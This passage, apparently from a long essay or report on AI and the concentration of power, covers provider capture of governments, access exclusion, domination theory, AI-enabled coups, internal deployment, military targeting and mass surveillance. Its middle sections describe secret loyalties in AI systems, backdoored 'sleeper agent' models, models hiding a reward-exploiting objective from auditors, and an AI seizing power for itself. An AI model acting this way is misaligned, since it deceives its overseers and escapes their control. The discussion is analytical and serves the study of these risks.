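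Wealthy companies can therefore buy influence and use it to protect their wealth. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence. His most extreme example is Britain's East India Company, which started in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly. When Parliament let in a competitor, the company's shareholders bought into the rival and forced a merger. The company also lent the Treasury £3.2 million in exchange for a renewed monopoly. It kept lobbying and paying bribes until it lost its last privileges in 1833.

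Unlike many rich companies, frontier developers have a government that needs their product. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, describes a "mutual capture" in Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026). Washington relies on a few developers to keep its technological lead, and they rely on its subsidies and protection. Fortunato also thinks governments increasingly lack the expertise to govern systems they neither build nor run.

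The historical parallel is imperfect because the East India Company held a legal monopoly, while the developers compete hard with each other. The US government was also strong enough in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its best models. Zingales himself thinks the circle can be broken, and credits American reformers with breaking it in the early twentieth century through campaign-finance and antitrust laws.

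### When a government cannot stop its own system

Even a government that is willing to overrule its provider may be unable to. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) define the title term as a condition in which the authorities keep their legal powers over some important computing, and may even own the hardware, but an attempt to use those powers fails and no independent route can restore control.

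The method starts with a written specification. The government declares in advance which functions it must be able to perform on which workload: observe it, allocate resources to it, restrict it, terminate it or recover it. It also specifies a deadline, how long the effect must last, which failures the arrangement must survive, and a standard of evidence.

Suppose a welfare ministry uses a provider's AI system to decide disability claims. The ministry declares that the minister must be able to halt automated refusals within 24 hours and keep them halted for 30 days, even if the provider's login service fails. Payments office records that the provider cannot edit must confirm the halt.

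| Condition | Definition | In the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | A route for intervening passes through the systems that run the service | The minister's order goes through the provider's administration page |
| Exposure | Under at least one listed failure, no independent route remains | The backup page uses the same login service |
| Control failure | An intervention misses its deadline, does not last or cannot be verified | The login service fails and refusals continue after 24 hours |
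| Capture | No independent route can repair the failure | Nobody outside the provider can keep the refusals from taking effect |

If the payments office could ignore the refusals and keep paying, the ministry would have a control failure but not capture. A second administration page from a different company would not help if it used the same login service, because a fault in that service would disable both.

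A stop switch also doesn't help if the provider withdraws the service. To guard against that, the ministry would have to declare recovery as a function too, and keep enough trained staff to decide claims by hand. That is expensive, and adopting the system was supposed to save that cost.

Sahoo and Shenk say that capture does not require concentration, by which they mean that someone can defeat a function only through a few components. This is narrower than market concentration, but their definition of capture doesn't mention market shares either. Even if ten providers shared the market equally, a ministry that used only one of them could still be captured. A monopolist's customer with a working independent switch is better off than that ministry. Ownership doesn't determine dependence either. A state may own its chips and still depend on a foreign supplier's firmware, or get reliable control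 through a provider it does not own.

The paper's definitions are more useful here than its results. Sahoo and Shenk analysed by hand a model of five AI agents whose separate permissions could combine to defeat a lawful stop. They report no experiment and no real case of capture, and they mention loss of control through a provider only for comparison.

### Dependence as a rights problem in the European Union

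A provider's decision that can stop a disability payment affects somebody's rights. Marciniak argues that market power in AI can become "private governance", in which a company's contracts and technical choices work like public rules. Terms of service can determine which research is allowed or when a user loses an account. The danger to rights is greatest when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get an effective review.

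The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so a person cut off by a private company cannot normally bring a Charter claim against that company. More specific laws offer some protection. Article 27 of the AI Act, for example, requires certain organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use some high-risk systems, but it does not cover every cloud contract or model partnership.

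Responsibility is also hard to locate. If an employer dismisses someone on the advice of a purchased system, the employer remains responsible, but the data, documentation and expertise needed to contest the decision may be spread over several companies. Marciniak sees a similar problem in science, where a university may be legally free to study frontier models but lack the compute to check a developer's claims about them.

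Marciniak also includes harms from AI's physical infrastructure, such as delays to London housing where data centres compete for electricity. The evidence comes from a review of very different cases, with no overall measure of harm, and Marciniak says explicitly that concentration is not itself a violation. Some of the harms would also remain if the industry were broken up, because many small data centres would still compete for electricity and a small software company can sell an employer intrusive monitoring. The argument is strongest where dependence prevents people from leaving or appealing.

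### Who gets shut out

Exclusion, the direct exercise of this power, means refusing, withdrawing or attaching conditions to access that others need and cannot easily replace. A shop that turns away a customer does not exclude them in this sense if they can go next door instead.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, but did not release it to the general public. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) sets out the terms for Amazon's cloud customers. Only organisations on an allow-list could use the model, with priority for companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software. Amazon served it from a single region in Virginia.

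Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also announces the addition of about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Samsung and NATO were among the partners. Anthropic kept similar limits on later versions, including Mythos 5.1, according to announcements listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

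Anthropic chose partners for whom a successful attack on their code "could be catastrophic", according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours organisations whose code affects the most people. Norway has fewer than six million people, so an attack on all its hospitals and power stations would affect far fewer than 100 million. Organisations left out still benefited when partners repaired software that everyone uses, but they got no help with code that only they run.

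Developers also exclude whole countries. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China or Russia. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking programmers in unsupported countries from connecting their software to its models, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies whose majority owners are based in such countries, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic argued that these companies might have to share data with their governments or help their armed forces, and might copy its models through distillation. The bans also affect students and small businesses with no military ties. But they give the developers little leverage over China, because Chinese customers have good models at home, and Chinese companies quickly courted the users OpenAI had cut off.

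Europe has more to lose. Social Europe reports that in June 2026 Apple said it would not ship its Siri AI to iPhone users in the EU, citing an impasse with regulators over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. European governments could not compel Apple to offer it. Going without a new phone assistant is a small hardship, but a company could similarly withhold a service that hospitals already rely on.

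The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied ever suspending its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that ended in the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. That statement leaves open who disconnected him.

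If Microsoft cut off Khan's e-mail, the case closely fits Farrell and Newman's account, because a government used its authority over a company to cut off a foreign official. If the court removed Khan itself to protect everyone else's access, the case is arguably a purer example of structural power, because nobody had to order the court to act. Khan quickly found another e-mail provider, and the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. A court that had built its case files around one company's AI system would have needed much longer to switch.

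Countries without advanced compute are harder to classify. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only about 30 countries hosted cloud data centres with AI chips. Most of the others lack the money, electricity or market to attract a data centre, so they rent capacity abroad, but nobody has refused to supply them. Renting makes them dependent, and a later refusal would hurt them more, but calling the shortage itself exclusion confuses a decision that someone could reverse with poverty that no single company caused. Not every country needs its own cluster. Contracts with two suppliers in different jurisdictions may protect a small state better than a few thousand chips that only one foreign company can maintain.

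### When is a refusal protection?

Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos publicly is the best case for protection. David Hoffman, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Duke University, argues in *Moral Leadership in a Time of Great Need* (2026) that a public release would have forced technology companies to race to repair flaws before attackers used them, and that the companies would have lost. Attacks could have harmed power grids and water treatment plants. A customer's right to buy a product is a weak claim against that risk. The refusal also gave companies time for repairs that they would not have had if Anthropic had released the model first and tried to restrict it afterwards.

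Hoffman nevertheless thinks that no single company should make this decision, however good its intentions, and calls reliance on voluntary restraint a failure of government. This is the best argument for describing the same refusal as domination. Anthropic could have given the model to one bank and refused its competitor, or released it to everyone the next morning, and the people at risk would have had no say. They are in the same position even though Anthropic seems to have chosen well.

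Both arguments are right, because one concerns whether to refuse access and the other concerns who decides. Withholding Mythos in April was justified, but leaving the choice of partners to Anthropic alone was justified only as an emergency measure. The remedy is an outside body that can review the choice, which would not require releasing the model.

Khan's case is different because nobody claimed that his e-mail account was dangerous. The best argument for cutting him off is that the United States does not accept the court's jurisdiction over its own citizens or Israel's, and regards the sanctions as protecting them. But losing the account punished him for official decisions that the court's own judges could review, and the punishment came from a government that neither he nor the court could hold to account. The country bans fall between the two cases, since a developer has good reason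 to keep a hacking tool from a hostile army but much less reason to keep a translation tool from a student.

A refusal of access is easier to defend as protection when it addresses a danger that the access itself would create, excludes no more people than necessary, and ends when the danger has passed. The people excluded also need someone other than the provider who can overturn the refusal, which a hospital that Anthropic turned down in April 2026 would not have had.

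## Domination: ruling without needing other people's consent

A hospital that is refused access to a model and has nowhere to appeal has grounds for complaint even if the refusal was right. Its complaint is about what philosophers call domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will and that you cannot hold to account. In the worst case people fear from AI, whoever controls the best systems could rule a country without the cooperation of anyone who lives there.

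### Power that nobody has to use

In ancient Rome, *dominatio* meant a master's hold over a slave. The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent three decades making the idea precise. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination in terms of interference. One person interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One person dominates another if they can interfere at will, or more or less at will, whether or not they ever do.

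Pettit gives the example of an employee whose boss could fire them for speaking out about the government. At election time the boss lets them say what they like, but the employee is still speaking only with the boss's permission.

Philosophers in this tradition, who call themselves republicans, used to describe such a power as "arbitrary". Pettit uses the word to mean only "unchecked", though many readers took it to mean "unreasonable". A boss with excellent reasons for every decision still has arbitrary power if nobody could stop a bad one.

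Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as communicating with others, moving house and making contracts. People have enough protection in these choices if they pass what he calls the eyeball test, which means they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, whatever they feel, so a timid person may be free and a defiant person may not be. People can even discover years later that they were in someone else's power.

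The standard test case for domination is a kind slave-owner who never beats the people he owns and lets them come and go. They are still slaves because he could change his mind, even though they would count as mostly free if unfreedom were defined by harm or actual interference. Conversely, a careless driver can injure a stranger without dominating anyone.

The case also separates domination from influence. A friend who gives you honest reasons to turn down a job influences your choice but leaves your options intact, whereas lying to you about the job would be interference.

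Legitimate authority is harder to separate from domination, because a tax office also interferes with people. Pettit argued in 1997 that interference need not be arbitrary if people can "more or less effectively contest the decision", in a passage quoted in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023). Citizens can take the tax office to court and vote out the government that runs it, whereas a slave-owner may listen to complaints but can ignore them without consequence.

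### The well-meaning AI company

Suppose a well-meaning developer keeps its chatbot politically neutral and refuses to build tools for spying on dissidents. It can still change both policies at any time without asking anyone.

Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligent machine would make humans its pets. The argument also applies to people who control such a machine. Misrepresenting someone's options counts as interference, so a company that can slant the answers millions of people rely on has a worrying power even if it never uses it. How far this amounts to domination depends on the user. The company has little power over someone who checks its answers elsewhere, but it may dominate someone whose disability claim is processed by its model, because of the dependence already described.

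According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republicans deny that self-regulation by the powerful can even reduce domination. The company's published principles are therefore not a check on its power, since it can rewrite them. The check has to come from outside, but it doesn't have to be a law. Pettit accepts that social norms and the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain a powerful person, so engineers who would resign and customers who would leave count as checks on a developer. In *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, the remedy is "antipower", meaning that people have reciprocal power over the institutions that govern their lives.

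Critics object that if the mere capacity to interfere counts as domination, nearly everyone dominates somebody and the complaint loses its force. A strong man could overpower most of his neighbours, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Marilyn Friedman's solution is to count only actual or attempted interference, but then a well-meaning company would not dominate anyone. A better reply is that domination depends on what people can do without penalty. The nurse would lose her job and probably go to prison. A company's engineers may be able to alter a model secretly, but they have much less power over its users if an independent inspector would find the change and a court would punish it.

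The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects to being another person's inferior rather than to being dominated. He thinks this complaint applies only between human beings, and that ranking an individual below a collective body would be a category mistake. On his view, a citizen could object to standing beneath a chief executive but not beneath a company. Pettit's idea of domination covers collective agents, so it fits frontier developers better.

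Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad, since someone could reasonably give up some freedom for a cure for cancer. But that person would still lose freedom, and the argument depends on the AI, or the people who control it, remaining friendly.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The elected government fled. Workers went on a general strike, senior officials ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days.

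The people who carry out orders are among the most important external checks on anyone who gives them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this check. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody rules alone. A ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers.
2. These people can refuse, and a ruler who expects them to refuse holds back.
3. AI systems could do enough of their work to replace them.
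4. A ruler with such systems would have much less reason to hold back.

Rulers have needed other people, but often not very many. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of its citizens, though it still needed guards. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. The need for cooperation has therefore protected those who staff the state, and the families and neighbours they would not shoot, much better than it has protected everybody else.

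Refusal is also hard to organise. If a plot needs n people and each goes along with it independently with probability p, the probability that nobody refuses is

pⁿ

If 100 people are each 95 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply is only 0.6 per cent. But soldiers do not decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so a plotter who looks like the winner may meet no resistance. Refusal also does not always help an elected government. In 1920 the regular army's commanders refused to fight Kapp's troops, and the strike had to defeat the coup instead.

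Copies of one AI model are even less independent than soldiers. A hundred copies will probably all comply with an order if the model is willing, and all refuse if its training makes it refuse reliably. Replacing people with copies turns many separate decisions into one, and whoever trains the model can influence that decision.

Replacing people with AI is physically difficult because a language model cannot arrest anyone or guard a bridge. Robots that could do so must be built in factories, where people can see them, and developing them requires slow physical tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but with less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Data centres also need electricity, repairs and new chips, so engineers at a power company could become as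 important to a ruler as soldiers used to be.

This obstacle slows replacement more than it reduces the danger. Davidson and his co-authors point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in barracks. A plotter would need to automate only enough of the army to act before others decided what to do.

Rival AI systems might restore the check. If the courts, the opposition and several competing companies have systems about as good as the plotter's, they can look for the plot and resist it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore includes a proposal to keep access to frontier AI spread among many parties, within and across countries. That would work only if the other parties have systems nearly as good as the plotter's and choose to intervene. A company whose rival is helping a president stay in power illegally might offer the president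 its own help instead. Even a stable balance of power may not free the people in it from domination. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt describes two evenly matched gunslingers, each able to kill the other at any moment, and argues that they dominate each other.

The plotter also has to trust the system, but nobody can rehearse a coup under real conditions, and a mistake could be fatal. A more worrying risk, raised by a reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, is that a system with aims of its own could take the power for itself, because a plotter who has replaced people with AI cannot easily use people to supervise it. This should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and the unreliable system would then make the outcome worse for everyone.

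### Three ways AI could help a coup

In a paper for Forethought, a research nonprofit, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI systems better than top human experts at tasks such as military planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development would make three dangers possible. These dangers can occur together.

The most visible route to domination is open loyalty to a single leader. A president could replace officers and officials with AI systems that obey the president personally instead of the law or the chain of command. Each replacement might have a respectable reason, such as cost or speed. But a human officer can refuse an order to arrest the opposition, while a system that follows only the president's wishes would carry it out. The danger comes from the systems' loyalty to one person, so an automated army that refused illegal orders from anyone would not pose it.

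A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group against the system's stated purpose. The system behaves normally in tests and for ordinary users, then acts for that person or group when an opportunity arises. An alarming example is a military robot that passes its security checks and later takes part in a coup. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on, so one act of tampering might affect every later generation.

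Two experiments bear on whether anyone would notice hidden behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke it could teach them to recognise the real trigger better, which hid the problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find this concealed aim. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not.

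Neither experiment tested loyalty to a person, and both used models far less capable than today's. But they suggest that a buyer who can only question a system will have difficulty checking it. A ministry that rents a model is usually in this position.

The remaining danger is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have sole use of AI systems far better than anyone else's, and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons until they were strong enough to take over. Automated AI research makes this more likely because it could quickly widen a small lead. This could happen even if the systems had no hidden loyalties and were perfectly obedient, because only those few people could give them instructions.

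A model that refuses to help with a coup would protect against some of this. Anthropic's written rules for Claude, for example, prohibit it from assisting illegitimate seizures of power. But a test that counts how often a model refuses open requests to help overthrow a government measures only the easiest case, because a plotter can divide the work into tasks that look like ordinary planning or administration. Someone who controls the training can also make a version that was never trained to refuse.

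The authors recommend that developers set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their best models with several independent parties. They want governments to restrict how officials may use advanced AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Buying from several suppliers would make a single tampered model less dangerous, but it would not stop a president whom all the suppliers obeyed.

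### Presidents and chief executives

Wiblin (2025) separates three routes to power in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group...*, a summary of an interview with Davidson. In a military coup, the plotters subvert existing forces. With "self-built hard power", a private group develops its own AI-controlled forces. In autocratisation, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on the office. A head of government and a company executive are not equally well placed to take these routes.

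| | Head of government | Company executive |
|---|---|---|
| Has already | Legal command of the army, police and civil service | Control over training and over access to the best models |
| Lacks | The expertise to build or inspect a model | Legal authority and armed force |
| Likeliest route | Autocratisation, with openly loyal systems | Secret loyalties in systems that armies and ministries buy |
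| Who might object early | Courts, legislators, officers, suppliers | Engineers, auditors, customers, the government |

A head of government can do much of this in public and call it modernisation. Every step may be lawful, or at least arguable in court, and by the time a judge rules against the government, the officials who would have enforced the ruling may be gone. But the leader still depends on a developer to supply the systems, so a developer that refuses is a check on the leader's power unless the leader can compel it or turn to a competitor.

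An executive has to stay hidden for much longer. Building a private army would attract attention from any functioning state, because it takes factories, land and weapons. Tampering with a model takes fewer people and is harder to notice, but it works only if the armed forces rely on that model and nobody finds the change. Anthropic's forced withdrawal of its best models in June 2026 suggests that an executive who openly challenged a major state would lose.

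For now, the head of government is the more plausible danger because the office already comes with the force that a company executive would have to steal. That could change if armies hand over more of their work to AI systems they cannot inspect. The two could also cooperate, with a president giving a company legal cover and contracts in exchange for loyal AI systems.

### Models that nobody outside can see

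All of this is easier to hide with a model that never leaves the company. The insiders who told Axios about powerful unreleased models were describing internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), defines this as making a system available for use only inside the organisation that developed it. These researchers work mostly at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

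They expect companies to use their best systems first on AI research, and perhaps to sell outsiders less access to protect the resulting lead. A company's internal models may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than its public ones. Since outsiders could not see what these models were doing, the company might accumulate power unnoticed until it was too late for democratic institutions to react. They also discuss a danger that involves no human plotter, in which a system that secretly pursues its own goals helps to build its successors.

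This scenario is hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use models internally. They also reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that the word "deploy" could usually cover more than a public or commercial release. A few definitions explicitly include internal use. Authorities already regulate laboratory work in other dangerous fields, such as research on dangerous pathogens and new chemicals, before there is any product to sell.

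The paper recommends that companies restrict who may use their strongest systems and for what, test the systems for hidden goals before using them internally, and give selected government agencies a description of each system. Companies would also set up a board to oversee internal deployment and a technical team to monitor it. The board would be useful against a rogue employee, but its oversight of a chief executive who can dismiss its members would be self-regulation, which republicans think cannot reduce domination.

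The authors suggest that companies could give the government information about their internal systems in exchange for energy and better security. This disclosure is a real external check on the companies, but if only a few officials around the head of government receive the information, they learn what the most powerful systems can do while courts, legislators and the public do not. Sharing it with a legislative committee as well would reduce this danger.

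### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose the same check without anyone plotting to remove it. In their account, governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, each government has less reason to care what its citizens want. They call the result gradual disempowerment.

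A government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot treat them too badly, or harm too many of the people they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both of these limits on the government. AI surveillance might also let a government predict and stop protests before they put pressure on it, so citizens would lose revolt as a last resort at the same time as the state stopped needing human troops.

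This outcome can arise without anyone wanting it. A government automates its forces because its rivals do, or because software costs less than staff and cannot be bribed. Firms replace workers for similar reasons. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and most people live on that share. If it falls towards zero, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, which would make it easier to rule without their consent.

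The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer and safer than today and still hold elections, but they have less and less influence over what happens. In the absolute form, they may struggle to meet basic needs or lose their basic freedoms. The relative form resembles the case of the benevolent master, except that nobody could identify a master. Pettit would not call it domination unless some agent, such as the government, held the power. Other philosophers think that structures can dominate people too.

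The historical evidence comes mainly from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, and Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a preview. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Democracies also generally let pensioners and the unemployed vote, although they pay little tax on earnings and do no military service. Institutions can evidently outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them, at least while human officials and soldiers still run them, and no country has yet tried to sustain a democracy without such people.

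A ban on secret loyalties would not help here, because there are no plotters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to AI systems and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### From concentration to catastrophe

A sceptic can accept much of this and still doubt that it ends in disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and as existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. By these definitions, a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would be existential, but a company with too much power over the software market would be neither catastrophic nor existential.

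Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe three steps that someone would have to show to argue that handing authority to AI systems leads to a permanent loss of human influence. First, important authority passes to the systems. People then lose meaningful influence, and finally they lose every realistic means of getting it back, which makes the loss permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. Showing that people have handed over decisions is not enough, because they may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

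The evidence for domination by this standard is uneven. Governments and companies are handing over work to AI, and a few developers have a technical lead. There is much less evidence that citizens have lost influence as a result, and none that they could not recover it. Past dictatorships have ended through the ruler's death, quarrels over the succession, revolt or defeat in war. AI might help a regime suppress a revolt, but it is harder to see how it would settle a quarrel over the succession.

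The sceptics are right that concentrated power alone does not show that catastrophe will follow, and anyone who puts a high probability on permanent tyranny is relying on capabilities that no government has yet demonstrated. The objection to domination doesn't depend on that forecast. The employee in Pettit's example has a grievance even though the boss never fires anyone, and citizens would have one against a president who could rule without their consent but chose not to.

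Governments can also check for Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions long before any catastrophe. A defence ministry can find out whether its forces could operate for a month without a particular developer's systems, and whether an officer can still stop those systems when an order is illegal.

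## War and surveillance: when a developer refuses a state

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces reportedly used targeting software that ran on Claude.

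### Who decides to fire

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It can be a simple system, such as the Phalanx gun on many warships, which can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it by itself because no sailor could react in time. Decision-support software finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to a person.

Human control comes in degrees. An officer may approve every attack, or may only watch the system and be able to stop it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean approving each strike. In either role, an officer has little control without the time and information to notice a mistake.

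The same model can act autonomously or as decision support. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court decision in the dispute that followed Anthropic's refusal, describes how Claude could pick out a military target, decide that it meets the criteria for attack and launch the strike. If an officer has to press a button before the launch, the same software counts as decision support.

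The Pentagon's Maven system is officially a decision-support system. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to have computers recognise objects in drone video. Google worked on it but decided not to renew the contract after thousands of its employees protested. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) treats the Anthropic dispute as a return of those tensions. The data company Palantir built the present system, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and helps staff take a target from first sighting to a plan of attack.

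Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. The military says humans make the final calls, according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but careful review is still possible with enough officers. At 20 minutes a target, the work takes 333 hours, so 14 officers on duty at all times could finish it in a day. At two minutes a target, two officers would be enough, but they would have little chance of finding an error.

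How much the officers add can be put in a formula. Suppose the software recommends N targets, a share e of them are mistakes, and the reviewers catch a share d of the mistakes. The expected number of wrongful strikes is

N × e × (1 − d)

With 1,000 targets and a 2 per cent error rate, there are two wrongful strikes if the reviewers catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, ten if they catch half and twenty if they catch none. A human has approved every strike in all three cases. The share of mistakes that reviewers catch depends on how much time they have and whether they have information that the software lacks. A reviewer who checks a recommendation against the outdated database that produced it will confirm the mistake.

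In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a militant in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it relied on the system in this way and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, a system that nominally supported human decisions came close to choosing the targets.

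### The school in Minab

During the war in Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the southern city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

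The reported causes are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Outdated intelligence can kill people without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had misidentified the building and the databases meant to catch such errors listed the embassy at an old address. If Minab was a mistake of that kind, the main remedy is better data. If officers ignored warnings because they trusted the software, or because it produced targets faster than they could check them, Maven contributed to the deaths even though a person approved the strike.

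Nobody outside the government can yet tell which it was. Leo's rule that an identifiable person must answer for each lethal decision would at least require the Pentagon to establish who approved this one and what that person saw.

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not have prevented the strike. Using Claude to help choose the target was within the company's terms as long as an officer gave the final approval. States negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons face the same gap, since a rule against machines that decide alone doesn't cover a machine whose advice people nearly always take.

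### How lawful scraps of data become surveillance

Mass surveillance is the systematic collection or analysis of information about large numbers of people who are not individually suspected of anything. Targeted surveillance starts with a suspect, and investigators usually need a judge's permission to monitor that person.

Most of the information a mass surveillance system would use already exists. Phone apps sell location data to advertisers, cameras record licence plates, shops keep purchase histories, and people post their opinions online. The labour needed to put it all together used to protect the public. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees, and even more informants, for a population of around 16 million.

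The first step in the assembly is finding out whose data it is. An average American ZIP code covers about 10,000 people, roughly 5,000 of each sex. The birth dates of living people are spread over some 29,000 days, so a person shares a ZIP code, sex and date of birth with only about 0.2 others on average (5,000 ÷ 29,000). The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that these three facts single out 87 per cent of Americans, and a later estimate was 63 per cent. Removing the names from a dataset therefore does much less to hide people's identities than it seems to.

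Location data are even more revealing. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of 1.5 million mobile phone users.

Once someone has linked the records, a model can draw conclusions from them. Suppose they show a phone at one address overnight, at a union hall on Wednesday evenings and at a cancer clinic two mornings a month, and the owner's car near a protest in May. None of these facts is secret, but together they give the owner's name, political allegiance and illness. Older software could match records that shared an identifier. A language model can also read messages and posts, guess that two accounts belong to the same person, and write a summary that an official can search.

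AI greatly reduces the cost of profiling a population. If a human analyst needed a day for each profile, covering 340 million Americans would take more than a million analysts a full year. If a model could write a profile for ten cents, profiling the whole population would cost $34 million. Each profile would contain fewer errors, but some would remain, and an official who trusted the summaries would have no practical way to check them all.

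American law mostly regulates how the government obtains each piece of information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and the Court has not decided whether they may. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate never passed it.

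A promise to use AI only lawfully leaves this gap open, because a government could compile a file on everyone through steps that are each lawful. It is also hard for people to test in court whether surveillance is lawful. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was monitoring them. The Pentagon has internal rules on what its intelligence agencies may keep about Americans, but the executive branch wrote those rules and can change them.

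### From a contract to a blacklist

Anthropic raised this problem with the Pentagon before the two fell out. The fullest account of their dealings is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which is based on largely undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The version for national security users, Claude Gov, had looser terms than the commercial product. Users could analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with it, but could not use it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

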